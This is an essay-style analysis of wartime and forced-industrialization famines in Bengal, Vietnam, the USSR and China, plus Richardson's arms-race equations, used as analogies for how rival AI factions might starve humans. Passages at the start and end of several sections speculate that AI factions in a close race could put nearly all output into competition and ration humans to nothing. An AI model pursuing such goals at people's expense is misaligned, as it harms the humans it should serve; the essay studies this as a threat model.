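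An AI faction with a robot workforce would still face a limit on mobilization, because its machines would need electricity and spare parts, and its factories would stop if it put too much into weapons. But the equivalent of Britain's two civilian workers would be making those parts instead of bread and coats, so the limit would no longer protect people. The Soviet Union gave less food to people whose work mattered less to the state. An AI faction might ration in a similar way, which would put every human in the lowest category if machines did all the work.

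The margin above subsistence would probably grow. If machines raised output per person to ten times the American level of 1938, the $800 in the example would be 1.3 percent of it. A faction that cared even slightly about people could then feed them with very little loss to its position, much as Britain gave bacon to pensioners who did no war work. But the same margin would let a faction put nearly 99 percent of its output into the contest before anyone starved, and a faction in a close enough race might want the rest too. Output in dollars also doesn't show what the economy produces. If the surplus were steel and computer chips, people could exchange it for food only if they owned some of it and someone was still farming.

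## Bengal 1943 and northern Vietnam 1944–45: famine under wartime procurement

In 1943, people in Bengal, a province of British-ruled India, were starving while British civilians received weekly rations of butter and bacon. Estimates of the deaths range from 800,000 to 3.8 million, and History Ireland's *Demographic crisis* gives a figure of over two million. A famine in Japanese-occupied northern Vietnam killed between several hundred thousand and two million people in 1944 and 1945. Britain and Japan were both taking food and transport for a war from places where many people already had barely enough to eat, though neither was trying to starve them.

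### How the war reached Bengal's villages

Ó Gráda (2010) calculates in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* that a normal year's rice crop in Bengal gave an adult about a pound of rice a day, or less than 2,000 calories. Japanese forces took Rangoon in March 1942, which ended imports of Burmese rice. Bengal had never bought much of it, but the province had little food to spare.

Fearing an invasion, officials removed what they considered surplus rice from the coastal districts. They also seized and destroyed boats that could carry ten or more people. Fishermen and boatmen lost their livelihoods, and moving rice around the province became more expensive.

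The main rice crop of 1942 then did badly. A cyclone hit Midnapur, on the western part of the coast, on October 16, and a fungal disease spread through the rice fields of western Bengal. The authorities suppressed details of the storm damage until January because the Japanese might have found them useful.

Calcutta's factories produced more than half of India's war-related output and employed up to a million people. In late December 1942 the authorities seized rice from mills and warehouses in and around the city to feed its "priority classes". The provincial government also bought grain on the market, sometimes with little limit on price.

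War spending pushed up prices all over India. In three northern cities, the cost of living for working-class families more than doubled between January 1942 and January 1944. Leo Amery, the British minister responsible for India, believed that the way India was paying for the war had caused the famine.

Rice prices rose even faster than other prices, and far more in Bengal than elsewhere. In early June 1943, a maund of rice (about 82 pounds) cost 30.5 rupees in one Bengali town, 18 in neighboring Bihar and a little over 6 in Sind, in the west of India. Normally traders would have bought rice where it was cheap and sold it in Bengal, but provinces such as Bihar had banned exports to protect their own supplies. Under a government plan, Bengal was to receive 370,000 tons of rice from the rest of India in the year from December 1942, but it got 44,000 tons in the first seven months.

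### Sen's account: enough food, but not for everyone

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that people can starve without any large fall in the food supply. Whether they starve depends on their *entitlement*, meaning the food they can get by growing it, earning money, trading or receiving aid. Sen calculated that Bengal had at least 9 percent more food per head in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine.

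Suppose a farm laborer earns half a rupee a day and spends all of it on rice for a family of four. The wage is hypothetical, but the prices come from Ó Gráda.

| Price per maund | Place and time | Rice per person per day | If the wage rises by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rupees | Calcutta, November 1942 | 16 ounces | 25 ounces |
| 20 rupees | Calcutta, five months later | 8 ounces | 12 ounces |
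| 40 rupees | Calcutta black market, late 1943 | 4 ounces | 6 ounces |
| 80 rupees | Parts of eastern Bengal, late 1943 | 2 ounces | 3 ounces |

With rice at 40 rupees, the laborer's family is starving even if he got a large raise. Sen argued that rural wages lagged far behind the price of rice. Farmers who grew enough rice for their own households did not have this problem, and neither did workers paid in rice.

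The price can rise like this because other people have more money to spend. Suppose villagers and war workers each spend 50 rupees on rice, and there are 100 sacks, so each group gets 50. If war pay triples what the workers spend, the two groups together spend 200 rupees on the same 100 sacks. The price doubles, and the villagers' 50 rupees buy only 25 sacks.

### Was there a real shortage?

Sen and Ó Gráda agree that British wartime policy helped cause the Bengal famine. Pseudoerasmus (2015) points out in *markets famine stop treating amartya sen as the last word* that Sen thought the main trigger was a price rise caused by speculation and hoarding, not a large shortfall in Bengal's own grain. The authorities also blamed hoarders, and they searched for hoarded rice in the summer of 1943.

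Searches for hoarded rice found very little. In June, food committees with 30,000 temporary workers searched the countryside, and for two days in August 2,850 officers searched 250,000 homes and businesses in Calcutta and neighboring Howrah. A confidential government memorandum concluded that the rural districts held a little over 300,000 tons, almost none of it surplus, and that the city had practically no hoards. The authorities did catch people who hoarded or overcharged for other goods. Of 622 prosecutions in July, 130 involved flour, 115 sugar and only 43 rice.

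Ó Gráda adds that if there had been large hoards, their owners would have sold them once the next harvest was safe, and prices would have fallen further than they did. Together with the searches, this is good evidence that the shortage was real and not the result of hoarding.

The size of the shortage is much less clear. In February 1943 a provincial minister put the crop at 6.9 million tons and the requirement at 9.3 million, a shortfall of about a quarter. A leading merchant thought the shortage was only a million tons. Nobody had carried out a proper sample survey of the rice crop, so neither figure is reliable, and Sen's 9 percent increase is based on the same poor statistics.

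But even a shortage at the low end could be deadly. If the war workers in the example keep buying their 50 sacks whatever the price, and the harvest yields 90 sacks instead of 100, the villagers get 40 sacks instead of 50. A 10 percent drop in the harvest has cut their food by 20 percent, and the poorest villagers will lose more than that.

The geography of the famine supports Sen on this point. The crop failed worst in western Bengal, but nearly two thirds of the excess deaths between mid-1943 and mid-1944 occurred in the east. Ó Gráda found that the fall in farm output across 24 districts explained almost none of the rise in the death rate. Eastern Bengal normally brought in rice from elsewhere, so its people were more exposed to high prices and broken transport. Ó Gráda is probably right that food was short, but Sen's theory better explains who went without.

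*Drought and Famine in India, 1870-2016* (Mishra et al., 2019) used weather records and simulations to estimate how dry India's soils were in those years, and linked five of the six major famines to drought. The exception was the famine of 1943, which Mishra told Al Jazeera resulted from "complete policy failure" (*Churchill’s policies to blame for 1943 Bengal famine*, 2019).

According to The Tribune, the study concluded that the famine had no direct link to drought or crop failure. The soil data can't rule out crop failure, because a cyclone and a fungus can ruin a crop in wet soil. Ó Gráda's weather records show unusually heavy rain in parts of western Bengal in the autumn of 1942. The Business Standard's *The politically induced famine of Bengal in 1943* reports above-average rainfall between June and September 1943, but by then people were already starving because of the previous crop.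 The study rules out drought as the cause, but it doesn't settle the argument between Sen and Ó Gráda.

### The war cabinet and the ships

By mid-July 1943 the viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, who had long blamed hoarders, was urgently asking London for grain. Amery took the request to the war cabinet on July 31. The cabinet held that hoarding was the problem and that imports would not solve it. It approved up to 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, which was to wait in Colombo for instructions, and 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley. On September 24 it decided that it could not divert ships to carry more grain to India before the next Indian harvest.

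The cabinet's defenders can say that it acted on what it had been told. Linlithgow, Amery and the Bengal government had all insisted for months that the province had enough food. Ships were also scarce. In early September the minister for war transport told Amery that he did not have enough even for the military operations the cabinet had already approved.

Ó Gráda blames a lack of political will to divert food from the war effort, along with Churchill's contempt for India. When Amery made a last plea for ships in November, Churchill began by complaining about Indians "breeding like rabbits".

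The defense based on bad information is reasonable for July but weak for late September, because on September 7 Linlithgow had sent Amery the memorandum showing that the searches had found almost nothing. Imports would have helped even if hoarding had been the cause, because hoarders who saw grain arriving would have had a reason to sell before the price fell.

There were too few ships to carry out the military plan and also send more grain to India, but the cabinet could have changed the plan. General Auchinleck, who commanded British forces in India, had told London that importing food was at least as important as importing munitions. Even the 150,000 tons of wheat and barley could have given about 1.8 million people a pound of grain a day for six months, if all of it had gone straight to Bengal. Changing the plan might have prolonged the war and led to more deaths elsewhere, though no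 one can say how many, so the cabinet was choosing which people to put at greater risk.

### Northern Vietnam

Japanese troops moved into French Indochina in 1940 but left French officials in charge until March 9, 1945. Japan wanted the colony's rice, most of which came from the Mekong delta in the south. The north was poorer and more crowded, and normally brought in rice from the south.

Gunn's *The Great Vietnamese Famine of 1944-45 Revisited* reviews the competing explanations for the famine. One is compulsory rice sales to the state. Each district had to sell an amount based on how much land it farmed, however bad the harvest. The state paid 19 piasters per 100 kilograms when the market price was 54. A family that owed 300 kilograms but had only 200 had to buy the other 100 for 54 piasters and sell it to the state for 19. That lost the family 35 piasters, nearly all of the 38 it received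 for its own 200 kilograms. In 1943, the quota took three quarters of many families' income.

Tonkin, the northernmost region, had to supply 130,305 tonnes of rice in 1943. In 1944 the figure rose to 186,130 tonnes, although drought and insects had cut the harvest by 19 percent.

Farmers also had less land for food. The Japanese made them uproot rice and plant jute for sacks, and cotton and oil crops also replaced rice and maize. These crops crowded out food by physically occupying the land, but this was probably a smaller cause of the famine than the compulsory sales. The historian David Marr, whom Gunn cites, says industrial crops took up only a small percentage of northern land.

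Food was also used as fuel. After American bombing cut off coal shipments from the north to Saigon in 1944, power stations burned rice and maize instead, and distillers turned rice into alcohol to replace gasoline. Some Vietnamese historians consider this use of rice for alcohol a major cause of the famine. However, the rice burned in Saigon would have saved lives in the north only if someone had been able to move it there.

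Before the war, sending enough rice from the south to the north would have been easy. But shipments fell from 126,670 tonnes in 1942 to 29,700 in 1943 and 6,830 in 1944, as American aircraft and submarines attacked the railway and coastal shipping. Marr estimates that 60,000 tonnes from the south by October 1944 could have prevented mass famine. According to an Allied report from that month, the damaged railway could carry at most 4,000 tons of cargo a month, so delivering 60,000 tonnes by rail would have taken more than a year.

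Gunn nonetheless thinks Japanese priorities mattered more than the bombing. Trains were still running on long stretches of the line, and the army controlled what they carried. When the Japanese built wooden ships in Saigon to ease the shortage of transport, they sent the first four to Singapore with 900 tons of rice. In a passage quoted in the case-study collection Mandala Projects, Gunn sees the famine as support for Sen's theory, because the south had rice to spare while the north starved.

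The compulsory sales strengthen the case against the occupiers. In 1944 these sales took about three times as much rice from Tonkin as Marr thinks the north needed from the south. Letting farmers keep a third of it would have supplied that amount without using any trains. Some of the rice probably fed northern towns, so leaving it with farmers would have moved part of the hunger to the towns, but the authorities were also stockpiling rice for the war.

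Huff (2019), in *Causes and consequences of the Great Vietnam Famine, 1944–5*, calls the typhoons that hit the coast the proximate cause of the famine. Bui Minh Dung, who holds Japan responsible, objects that the great floods came in August 1945, after the famine. That date is correct, but the objection leaves out the storms that damaged the autumn crop of 1944.

Drought hit northern Annam, just south of Tonkin, in 1937 without causing mass starvation. The French government handed out rice, restricted exports and offered 192,000 days of paid work on roads and bridges. The crop failure of 1944 may have been worse, but nobody mounted a similar relief effort. Huff argues that Japan, the United States and the French administration could each have limited the famine or even reversed it, but that under the pressure of war none did. Boats carrying rice from the south reached Tonkin in late June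 1945, when the worst was over.

French estimates put the deaths at 600,000 to 700,000, official Vietnamese figures at one to two million, and Huff at a million.

### People the war could do without

In Bengal, the authorities protected the people whose work they needed. Calcutta's munitions workers had first claim on rice, while laborers and fishermen a day's journey away had to pay the market price. Amery knew how the cabinet thought, so he argued for relief on military grounds, warning that the famine would hurt troop morale and supply operations. The cabinet was not persuaded, and he wrote in his diary that Churchill might be right that starving Bengalis mattered less than starving Greeks "from the war point of view".

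British pensioners were no more useful to the war than Bengali villagers, but Britain had enough grain and a government that answered to its voters. Sen argues that famines are unlikely in democracies because a free press and elections force governments to act. Bengal's newspapers eventually printed shocking photographs, but Bengalis could not vote out the war cabinet. People living under an AI faction might have no more influence over it than Bengalis had over that cabinet.

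The Vietnamese case is more troubling in one respect, because the occupiers took too much rice even though they needed northern farmers to grow it. Farmers' deaths would reduce later harvests, but a power that expects a decisive battle within months has little reason to care about those harvests.

Bengal also shows that relief may not come even when the amount needed is relatively small. The merchant's estimate of the shortage, a million tons of grain, was a twentieth of the food that Britain had imported each year before the war. But delivering it required ships, which the military was short of. An AI faction could likewise be short of the electricity or land that humans need, however large its total output.

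## The Soviet Union 1932–33 and China 1959–61: famine under forced industrialization

Between 5 and 10.8 million people died in the Soviet famine that peaked in early 1933, and between 16.5 and 45 million died in the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961. *Comparing the Soviet and Chinese Famines* (Bianco, 2016) points out that both countries were at peace and had enough transport to move food to the hungry. Their governments were building heavy industry as fast as they could and paying for it with grain. Most of the dead were peasants, many of whom had grown that grain.

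### Catching up with stronger countries

Fear of foreign powers was one reason for the rush to industrialize. In February 1931 Stalin told Soviet industrial managers that their country was 50 to 100 years behind the advanced countries and would be crushed unless it caught up in ten. China began its campaign for rapid industrialization, the Great Leap Forward, on January 1, 1958. *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) reports that a newspaper editorial that day called on the country to catch up with Britain in fifteen years and with the United States in twenty to thirty. Prestige among communist states may have mattered too. The Independence Institute's *Central Planning Gone Wild*, a think-tank commentary, reports that Mao made British steel production his target right after the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 of overtaking American steel production.

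Rivalry explains the pace of industrialization better than it explains the scale of the famines. Neither country was fighting for survival, and both could have industrialized more slowly. Their leaders thought they could sustain the faster pace because they believed that large mechanized farms would produce far more than family plots. If that had been true, millions of farmers could have moved to factories and the farms would still have produced plenty of food.

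### How grain paid for factories

A country with little industry has to buy its first machines abroad, and China had little to sell except what its farms produced. Until the mid-1970s, farm products and goods made from them, such as textiles, made up more than 70 percent of its exports. Farms also had to feed factory workers who no longer grew their own food. The Soviet urban population rose from 26 million in 1928 to 38 million in 1933, and China's grew by 16.5 million in the years up to 1959.

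Both governments took the grain by procurement, meaning compulsory purchase at prices far below what farmers would have accepted. To make this easier, they collectivized agriculture, merging family farms into large units whose harvest officials could control. The Soviet government began forcing peasants into collectives in late 1929, and by the summer of 1932 more than 60 percent of rural households belonged to one. Bernstein writes in *Stalinism, Famine, and Chinese Peasants* that the "first commandment" for rural officials was to deliver the full quota whatever the conditions.

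Collectivization also badly damaged farming. Soviet peasants who were about to lose their animals ate them or stopped looking after them, and between 1929 and 1932 the number of horses fell by 42 percent and cattle by 40 percent. The government exiled about two million people as *kulaks*, its name for better-off peasants, who were often more productive farmers. *Stalin's Famine* cites research by the economist Natalya Naumenko showing that the weather does not predict the fall in Ukraine's harvest, and that more collectivized districts had higher mortality.

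### Ukraine's harvests

The Soviet government exaggerated its published harvest figures. In *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024) reconstructed the real harvests by combining the amount of grain the state collected, which officials had counted directly, with a secret planning report that gave this amount as a share of the harvest. The grain figures for Ukraine are in millions of tons.

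| Harvest | Total | Taken by the state | Left in the countryside | Share taken | Deaths per 1,000 people in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 23.2 | 7.7 | 15.5 | 33% | about 18, the usual rate |
| 1931 | 16.8 | 7.3 | 9.5 | 43% | about 22 |
| 1932 | 9.1 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 46% | about 60 |

Stalin eased the pressure on the peasants in 1930. But according to *Stalin’s and Mao’s Famines*, he launched a new assault in 1931, along with a new wave of industrial investment, because he was convinced he had already won the war against the peasantry. The 1931 harvest fell by 28 percent, but the state took almost as much grain as the year before, which left the countryside with 39 percent less. Hungry families ate their seed grain, which reduced the next harvest.

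In 1932 the state lowered its grain targets, and collections fell almost as steeply as the harvest. But it still took nearly half of the poor harvest, which left each person in the countryside with little more than half a kilogram of grain a day, about 30 percent less than Markevich and colleagues estimate they needed.

If Ukraine had kept all its grain, its 1932 harvest would have given everyone there, including city dwellers, 0.79 kilograms a day. That is just above the estimated requirement of 0.778, and ordinary storage losses would have brought it slightly below. But the requirement allows for hard physical work, and people can survive on less. The other Soviet republics had about a kilogram per person a day without any Ukrainian grain, so they did not need it to avoid famine. Bianco cites a calculation by the historian Felix Wemheuer that the grain the Soviet Union exported in 1932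 and 1933 could have fed all the victims.

### China's imaginary harvest

Chinese investment rose from 24.9 percent of national income in 1957 to 43.8 percent in 1959, and most of it went to heavy industry. That left little for consumption in one of the world's poorest countries.

The government also moved people out of farming. In the winter of 1957–58 it mobilized more than 100 million peasants for irrigation works, land reclamation and "backyard furnaces", which produced low-quality iron. In 1958 it recruited 16.4 million rural workers to the cities. The agricultural workforce shrank by 38 million in a year. A former commune official told An or one of his co-authors that 1958 had been "a year of bumper crops without a bumper harvest". Some of the crop rotted in the fields.

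Local officials competed to report the highest yields. The forecast for 1958 was 525 million tons of grain, compared with 195 million the year before. The government then announced a harvest of 375 million tons, which it cut to 250 million in August 1959. The current figure is 200 million, which An and colleagues suspect is partly a guess. Because the country seemed to have more grain than it could store, officials encouraged communes to plant other crops, and the area sown with grain fell by more than 13 percent between 1957 and 1959.

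The table uses An and colleagues' figures. The harvests of 1959 and 1960 follow from the percentage declines they report.

| | Harvest (million tons) | Taken by the state (million tons) | Left per rural person (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 195 | 46 | 273 |
| 1958 | 200 | – | – |
| 1959 | about 170 | 64 | 193 |
| 1960 | about 143 | – | 182 |

China's harvest fell by 13 percent between 1957 and 1959, but the grain left for each rural person fell by 29 percent. Deaths peaked in the first months of 1960, after villages had run out of grain from the 1959 harvest.

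China's net grain exports rose to 3.95 million tons in 1959, from an average of 2.11 million a year between 1953 and 1957. The 1959 exports were about 2 percent of the harvest, so buying foreign machinery took much less grain than feeding the cities did. Even so, Wemheuer calculates that the grain exported in 1960 could have saved more than five million lives.

### Why the harvest collapsed

An and colleagues tried to measure what caused the fall in grain output, using records from 25 provinces for 1954 to 1977. They related each province's harvest to its labor, land, animals, machinery, fertilizer and weather. They used the grain left in the countryside after earlier harvests to estimate how well fed the workers were, and growth in steel and iron output to estimate how many people had left farming for the furnaces.

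By their estimate, excessive procurement caused 51.7 percent of the collapse, because underfed peasants could not plant and harvest as much. Diverting labor and other resources caused 28.6 percent. Wasteful communal dining halls accounted for 17.5 percent and weather for 16.2 percent, while more fertilizer and machinery offset 15.8 percent.

These percentages come from a draft. The published version, *The Great Leap Forward* (Li and Yang 2005), attributes 61 percent of the collapse to procurement and diversion together, down from about 80 percent in the draft. A change that large is a reason not to rely on the exact split. The measure of workers' strength is also imperfect, since a village that had given up too much grain was short of seed as well as food. The estimates still make it hard to blame the collapse mainly on the weather, as the Chinese government did.

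### A fixed quota and a bad harvest

When harvests fell in the Soviet Union and China, the state took its share first, so farmers bore the loss. In Germany during the First World War, the cities lost most because farm families ate first.

In a hypothetical example, two villages have 100 people each. Before the harvest, officials set quotas meant to leave each village with 30 tons of grain, or 300 kilograms per person. Both villages then harvest a fifth less than expected.

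| | Poorer village | Richer village |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 40 tons | 80 tons |
| Quota | 10 tons | 50 tons |
| Actual harvest | 32 tons | 64 tons |
| Left after the quota | 22 tons | 14 tons |
| Reduction in what the village keeps | 27% | 53% |

In general, if the quota is a share *q* of the expected harvest and the harvest falls short by a share *d*, the village loses *d*/(1 − *q*) of the grain it expected to keep. The richer village produces twice as much as the poorer one but keeps only 140 kilograms per person, compared with 220 in the poorer village, and it still has to set aside seed. If officials had taken the same percentages of the actual harvest, each village would have kept 24 tons and the state would have received 48 tons instead of 60.

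Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961*, argue that millions of people died because of how the state procured grain. Procurement was progressive, because the state took a larger share from productive regions, and inflexible, because it set the amounts in advance from past harvests. The government was slow to learn of bad harvests and could not easily adjust how much it took.

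They begin by observing that the countryside as a whole had food. They estimate that it kept 2,329 calories per person per day from the 1959 harvest, and that people needed 804 to stay alive and 1,871 for heavy labor and healthy children. The 804 figure seems much too low for people who had to live on it for months. Their estimate of the food supply may also be too high, since it counts grain that the state took and later returned. An and colleagues' estimate, which leaves that grain out, is 193 kilograms per person a year, or about 1,900 calories a day, and some of this was seed. Even so, an average close to what a laborer needs would not have caused mass starvation if people had shared the grain evenly.

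Meng and colleagues then compared 19 provinces, which had about 87 percent of the famine deaths. Because officials had exaggerated harvests, the researchers estimated them from weather, land and population. More productive provinces did not have higher mortality in normal years, but they did during the famine. If one province was one standard deviation more productive than another, its mortality rose by about half a standard deviation more. They found a similar pattern in 511 counties, using the number of people born in each year who were still alive in 1990. Counties with better conditions for growing grain had fewer survivors among people born in the famine years.

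Political fanaticism does not seem to explain the pattern, since the more productive provinces were, if anything, less zealous about the Great Leap. Meng and colleagues estimate that inflexible, progressive procurement caused 32 to 43 percent of the deaths, though this range is uncertain because they had to infer the procurement targets from past production. A market famine would also be hard to reconcile with the pattern, because in a market famine people usually die where food is scarce and expensive.

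### False reports and late corrections

In Guangshan, a county in Henan province, officials reported a harvest of 239,280 tons when the true figure was 88,392. They set the levy at 75,500 tons, which was 32 percent of the reported harvest but 85 percent of the real one. Officials collected 62,500 tons, then began a brutal campaign to find the grain they thought peasants were hiding.

Local officials lied about harvests out of fear and ambition. They could lose their jobs or worse for reporting a poor harvest, and might be promoted for reporting a record one. Each level of government added its own exaggerations, so the national figures became badly distorted, more so in China than in the Soviet Union. Mao's government blamed local officials afterwards, but in 1958 it had urged them to overcome "reactionary conservatism". When the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the Great Leap in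 the summer of 1959, Mao removed him and stepped up the campaign.

Officials falsified death records as well as harvest figures. Near Kyiv, a village official had to rewrite his report to list old age as the cause of death for everyone who had starved, including one-year-olds. Hiding the famines also cut both countries off from foreign help of the kind Lenin had accepted in 1921.

In China the state collected 67.4 million tons of grain in 1959 and later returned almost 20 million to the producers, too late for many of them. The government did not begin a systematic response until the summer of 1960, after much of the dying was over.

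AI factions could measure harvests by satellite, so they would not have to trust village officials. Better information might have prevented part of the Chinese disaster. It would probably have helped less in the Soviet Union, where news of starvation reached Moscow after the 1931 harvest and the government did not lower its collections that year.

### Did Stalin mean to starve Ukraine?

The famine killed 2.6 to 3.9 million people in Ukraine. The historians Robert Conquest and Anne Applebaum, as Markevich and colleagues summarize them, see it as intentional Soviet terror against Ukraine. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft consider it an unintended result of policies that were not biased against Ukrainians. In their view, Ukraine suffered more because it was a major farming region and had bad weather. The dispute matters here because the resource argument is about deaths that nobody intends.

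No one has found an order from Stalin to starve Ukrainians. People also starved in parts of Russia, and 1 to 1.5 million died in Kazakhstan. The government reduced its grain targets and sent Ukraine 176,200 tons of aid in 1932, although the aid came to only about 15 grams per person per day.

The government's actions as the crisis grew support Conquest and Applebaum's position. In August 1932 Stalin wrote that the government "could lose Ukraine". In December the party leadership accused Ukrainian nationalists of sabotaging grain collection and ordered regional authorities to crush resistance. Officials punished villages that missed their targets by seizing their other food and cutting off deliveries of goods. In January 1933 Moscow closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus, so that starving peasants could not leave. Meanwhile, state shops in some of the worst-hit Ukrainian districts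 sold food to anyone who had gold or silver.

Markevich and colleagues tested the two explanations with data from 19 provinces in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. Provinces with less grain per person did not have higher mortality, as they should have if low production caused the deaths. Among provinces with similar harvests, those with more ethnic Ukrainians had higher mortality. The estimated difference between an entirely Ukrainian province and one with no Ukrainians was 51 deaths per 1,000 people. The pattern also held outside Ukraine, but not for other ethnic minorities on average or in the Russian famine of 1892.

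The state also took more grain from Ukrainians: its share of the harvest was an estimated 18 percentage points higher in an entirely Ukrainian province than in one with no Ukrainians. Markevich and colleagues calculate that famine deaths in Ukraine would have been 92 percent lower if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as others, and that biased grain collection accounts for roughly half of that difference.

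These percentages are uncertain, partly because the calculation covers about 1.5 million excess deaths in Ukraine, well below the usual estimates. With only 19 provinces, the researchers also cannot fully separate the effect of ethnicity from that of resistance to collectivization, which was especially strong among Ukrainians. They suggest that the Bolsheviks repressed Ukrainians to control agriculture, which would make ethnicity and resistance parts of the same explanation.

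The evidence for bias is strong enough that Davies and Wheatcroft are probably wrong about the policy. But taking more food from a group does not prove a plan to kill it, and Stalin may have wanted grain and obedience without caring how many people died. Either way, Ukraine is a poor example of harm done without hostility toward the victims.

China is a much better comparison. Its famine showed little ethnic pattern and killed rural people, who were the Communist Party's main supporters. Bianco blames Mao's incoherent policies and refusal to admit mistakes, not murderous intent. Yet officials treated hungry people who failed to deliver grain as thieves and political enemies. A government can begin taking food without hostility toward the people who grow it, then become hostile when they resist.

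### Who got food, and why

Both governments fed the cities better than the countryside. City workers were useful but also dangerous. Food riots in Petrograd had helped bring down the tsar in 1917. Peasants were easier to isolate. The Soviet Union introduced internal passports in December 1932 to keep them out of the cities, and China already had a registration system that did the same. When China reduced urban rations during the famine, it usually kept them above subsistence.

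China ended its famine by reversing the policies that had caused it. It sent tens of millions of workers back to the villages and let families grow some of their own food again. In 1961 it shipped large amounts of grain to the countryside, using up 30 million tons of reserves, and began importing more grain than it exported. The state had been adding only 4 or 5 million tons to its reserves each year, so much of that grain must already have been in storage when people were starving.

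An and colleagues' model helps explain why a government that cared only about industry would still reverse course. In the model, a farm worker's strength *h* depends on past strength and on food eaten, *c*:

*h*ₜ = *δh*ₜ₋₁ + *c*ₜ

Here *δ* is the share of a worker's strength that lasts from one year to the next. Stronger workers grow more grain, and whatever the state doesn't take becomes their food for the following year. The planner wants as much industrial output as possible and values food only because people can't work without it.

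In the simulation, the planner expects collectivization to raise farm productivity by 40 percent, but productivity falls by 5 percent. The planner moves workers into industry and takes more grain, and the next year the remaining farmers are too weak to grow as much. Once the planner discovers the mistake, it sends workers back to the farms and leaves them more food, because industry can't continue without their grain. A less patient planner lets farmers become weaker, even in the long run, because it cares less about future output. An AI faction in a close race would also have reason to be impatient, and if machines did its farming, it would not need to restore people's strength.

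Markevich and colleagues found that after the famine, Soviet farm production recovered much sooner than the rural population did. The government's allocation of tractors suggests that it was using machines to replace some of the workers it had lost.

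## Peacetime arms races: before 1914, the Cold War and North Korea

Countries that compete without fighting usually spend far less on their armed forces than countries at war. The European powers spent roughly 2 to 5 percent of national income on theirs in 1913. The United States spent 42 percent of its output on the military in 1944, but less than 10 percent in all but a few years of the Cold War. North Korea is the main exception. By outside estimates, its military has taken about a fifth of its output or more for decades, and hundreds of thousands of North Koreans starved in the 1990s. If AI factions behaved like Britain before 1914, their rivalry would take very little from people. The argument that an arms race would starve humans of resources therefore depends on there being a reason to expect the factions to behave more like North Korea.

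### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, served in an ambulance unit during the First World War and began there to describe the causes of war in equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares their influence on the study of arms races to that of supply and demand curves on the study of markets. For two countries with arms levels *x* and *y*, the equations are:

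*dx*/*dt* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

*dy*/*dt* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left side of each equation is how fast that country's arms are growing. The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and *a* and *b* measure how much the cost of its own arms slows it down. The terms *g* and *h* represent grievances, which make a country arm even if its rival has no weapons. These terms are negative if the country is content.

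To see when the race settles down, suppose the second country holds its arms at *y*. The first keeps arming until the cost cancels out the other two terms, at *x* = (*ky* + *g*)/*a*. Each extra unit of arms in the second country therefore ends up adding *k*/*a* units in the first, and by the same reasoning each extra unit in the first adds *l*/*b* in the second. One extra unit that goes all the way round comes back as *kl*/*ab* units. If *ab* is greater than *kl*, this is less than one, so every round is smaller than the last and the two countries settle at

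*x* = (*bg* + *kh*)/(*ab* − *kl*) and *y* = (*lg* + *ah*)/(*ab* − *kl*).

If *ab* is less than *kl*, every round is larger than the last. With positive grievances on both sides, arms then grow without limit.

The outcome is very sensitive to cost when the two products are nearly equal. For example, two identical countries might each react with a strength of 0.2 and have a grievance of 5.

| Cost coefficient (*a* = *b*) | Where each country's arms settle |
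|---|---|
| 0.30 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 100 |
| 0.21 | 500 |
| 0.10 | They never settle |

Two contented countries can also enter an arms race. If the reaction is 0.3, the cost coefficient 0.2 and the grievance −5, both will disarm if they start below 50 and arm if they start above it. According to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, Richardson thought much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is only defensiveness.

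Richardson described *a* and *b* as fatigue and expense. In a human state, much of this pressure against arming comes from citizens, who resist taxes, avoid conscription, vote governments out and sometimes riot. An AI faction without citizens would lack that part of *a*, though its weapons would still take resources it could have used to build factories and power plants.

Smith points out that *a* and *b* could equally represent bureaucratic inertia, or the speed at which a country moves toward the level of arms it wants. The equation is the same in each case, so a statistical estimate of *a* can't show whether *a* reflects public resistance.

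Richardson also considered countries that react to the gap between their rival's arms and their own, rather than to the rival's total. In this version the race always settles, because a country that has caught up has less reason to continue. He rejected it as an adequate description because arms races do occur, but he had no doubt that such rivalry had some effect. The version is a reasonable objection to the idea that any competition must escalate, since factions that wanted only to keep level with each other might stop well short of total mobilization.

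### The race before 1914

Richardson tested his equations on the defense budgets of the two continental alliances. The figures are in millions of pounds.

| | 1909 | 1910 | 1911 | 1912 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Russia | 115.3 | 119.4 | 127.8 | 145.0 | 166.7 |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | 83.9 | 85.4 | 87.1 | 93.7 | 122.3 |
| Total | 199.2 | 204.8 | 214.9 | 238.7 | 289.0 |

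The total rose by £5.6 million in the first year, then by £10.1 million, £23.8 million and £50.3 million. If both alliances have the same coefficients, the equations imply that these increases fall on a straight line when plotted against the total, and they very nearly do. The yearly increase was about 0.73 times the amount by which spending exceeded £195 million, so the excess roughly doubled each year.

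The fit is less impressive than it looks, because it matches a line with two adjustable numbers to only four points. Smith adds that exponential growth can come from pressures within each country, such as an arms industry that lobbies for orders, or from both sides reacting to a third. Later researchers have found only limited evidence that military budgets follow stable equations like Richardson's.

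The equations also have no budget limit, so projected spending can keep growing even after the countries would have run out of money. If the 1909–13 trend had continued, the four countries would have been spending about £3.8 billion a year by 1918, thirteen times as much as in 1913. The model can show how an arms race gets going, but to study total mobilization it would need to include the economy.

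The naval race between Britain and Germany shows where the cost term came from. Germany passed laws in 1898 and 1900 to build a large battle fleet. Britain already had a policy of keeping its navy as large as the next two combined, which Smith gives as a historical example of a reaction function. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much stronger than its predecessors that both countries had to start building again. In 1909 the British government was divided between ordering four dreadnoughts and six, but it ordered eight during a scare over German shipbuilding.

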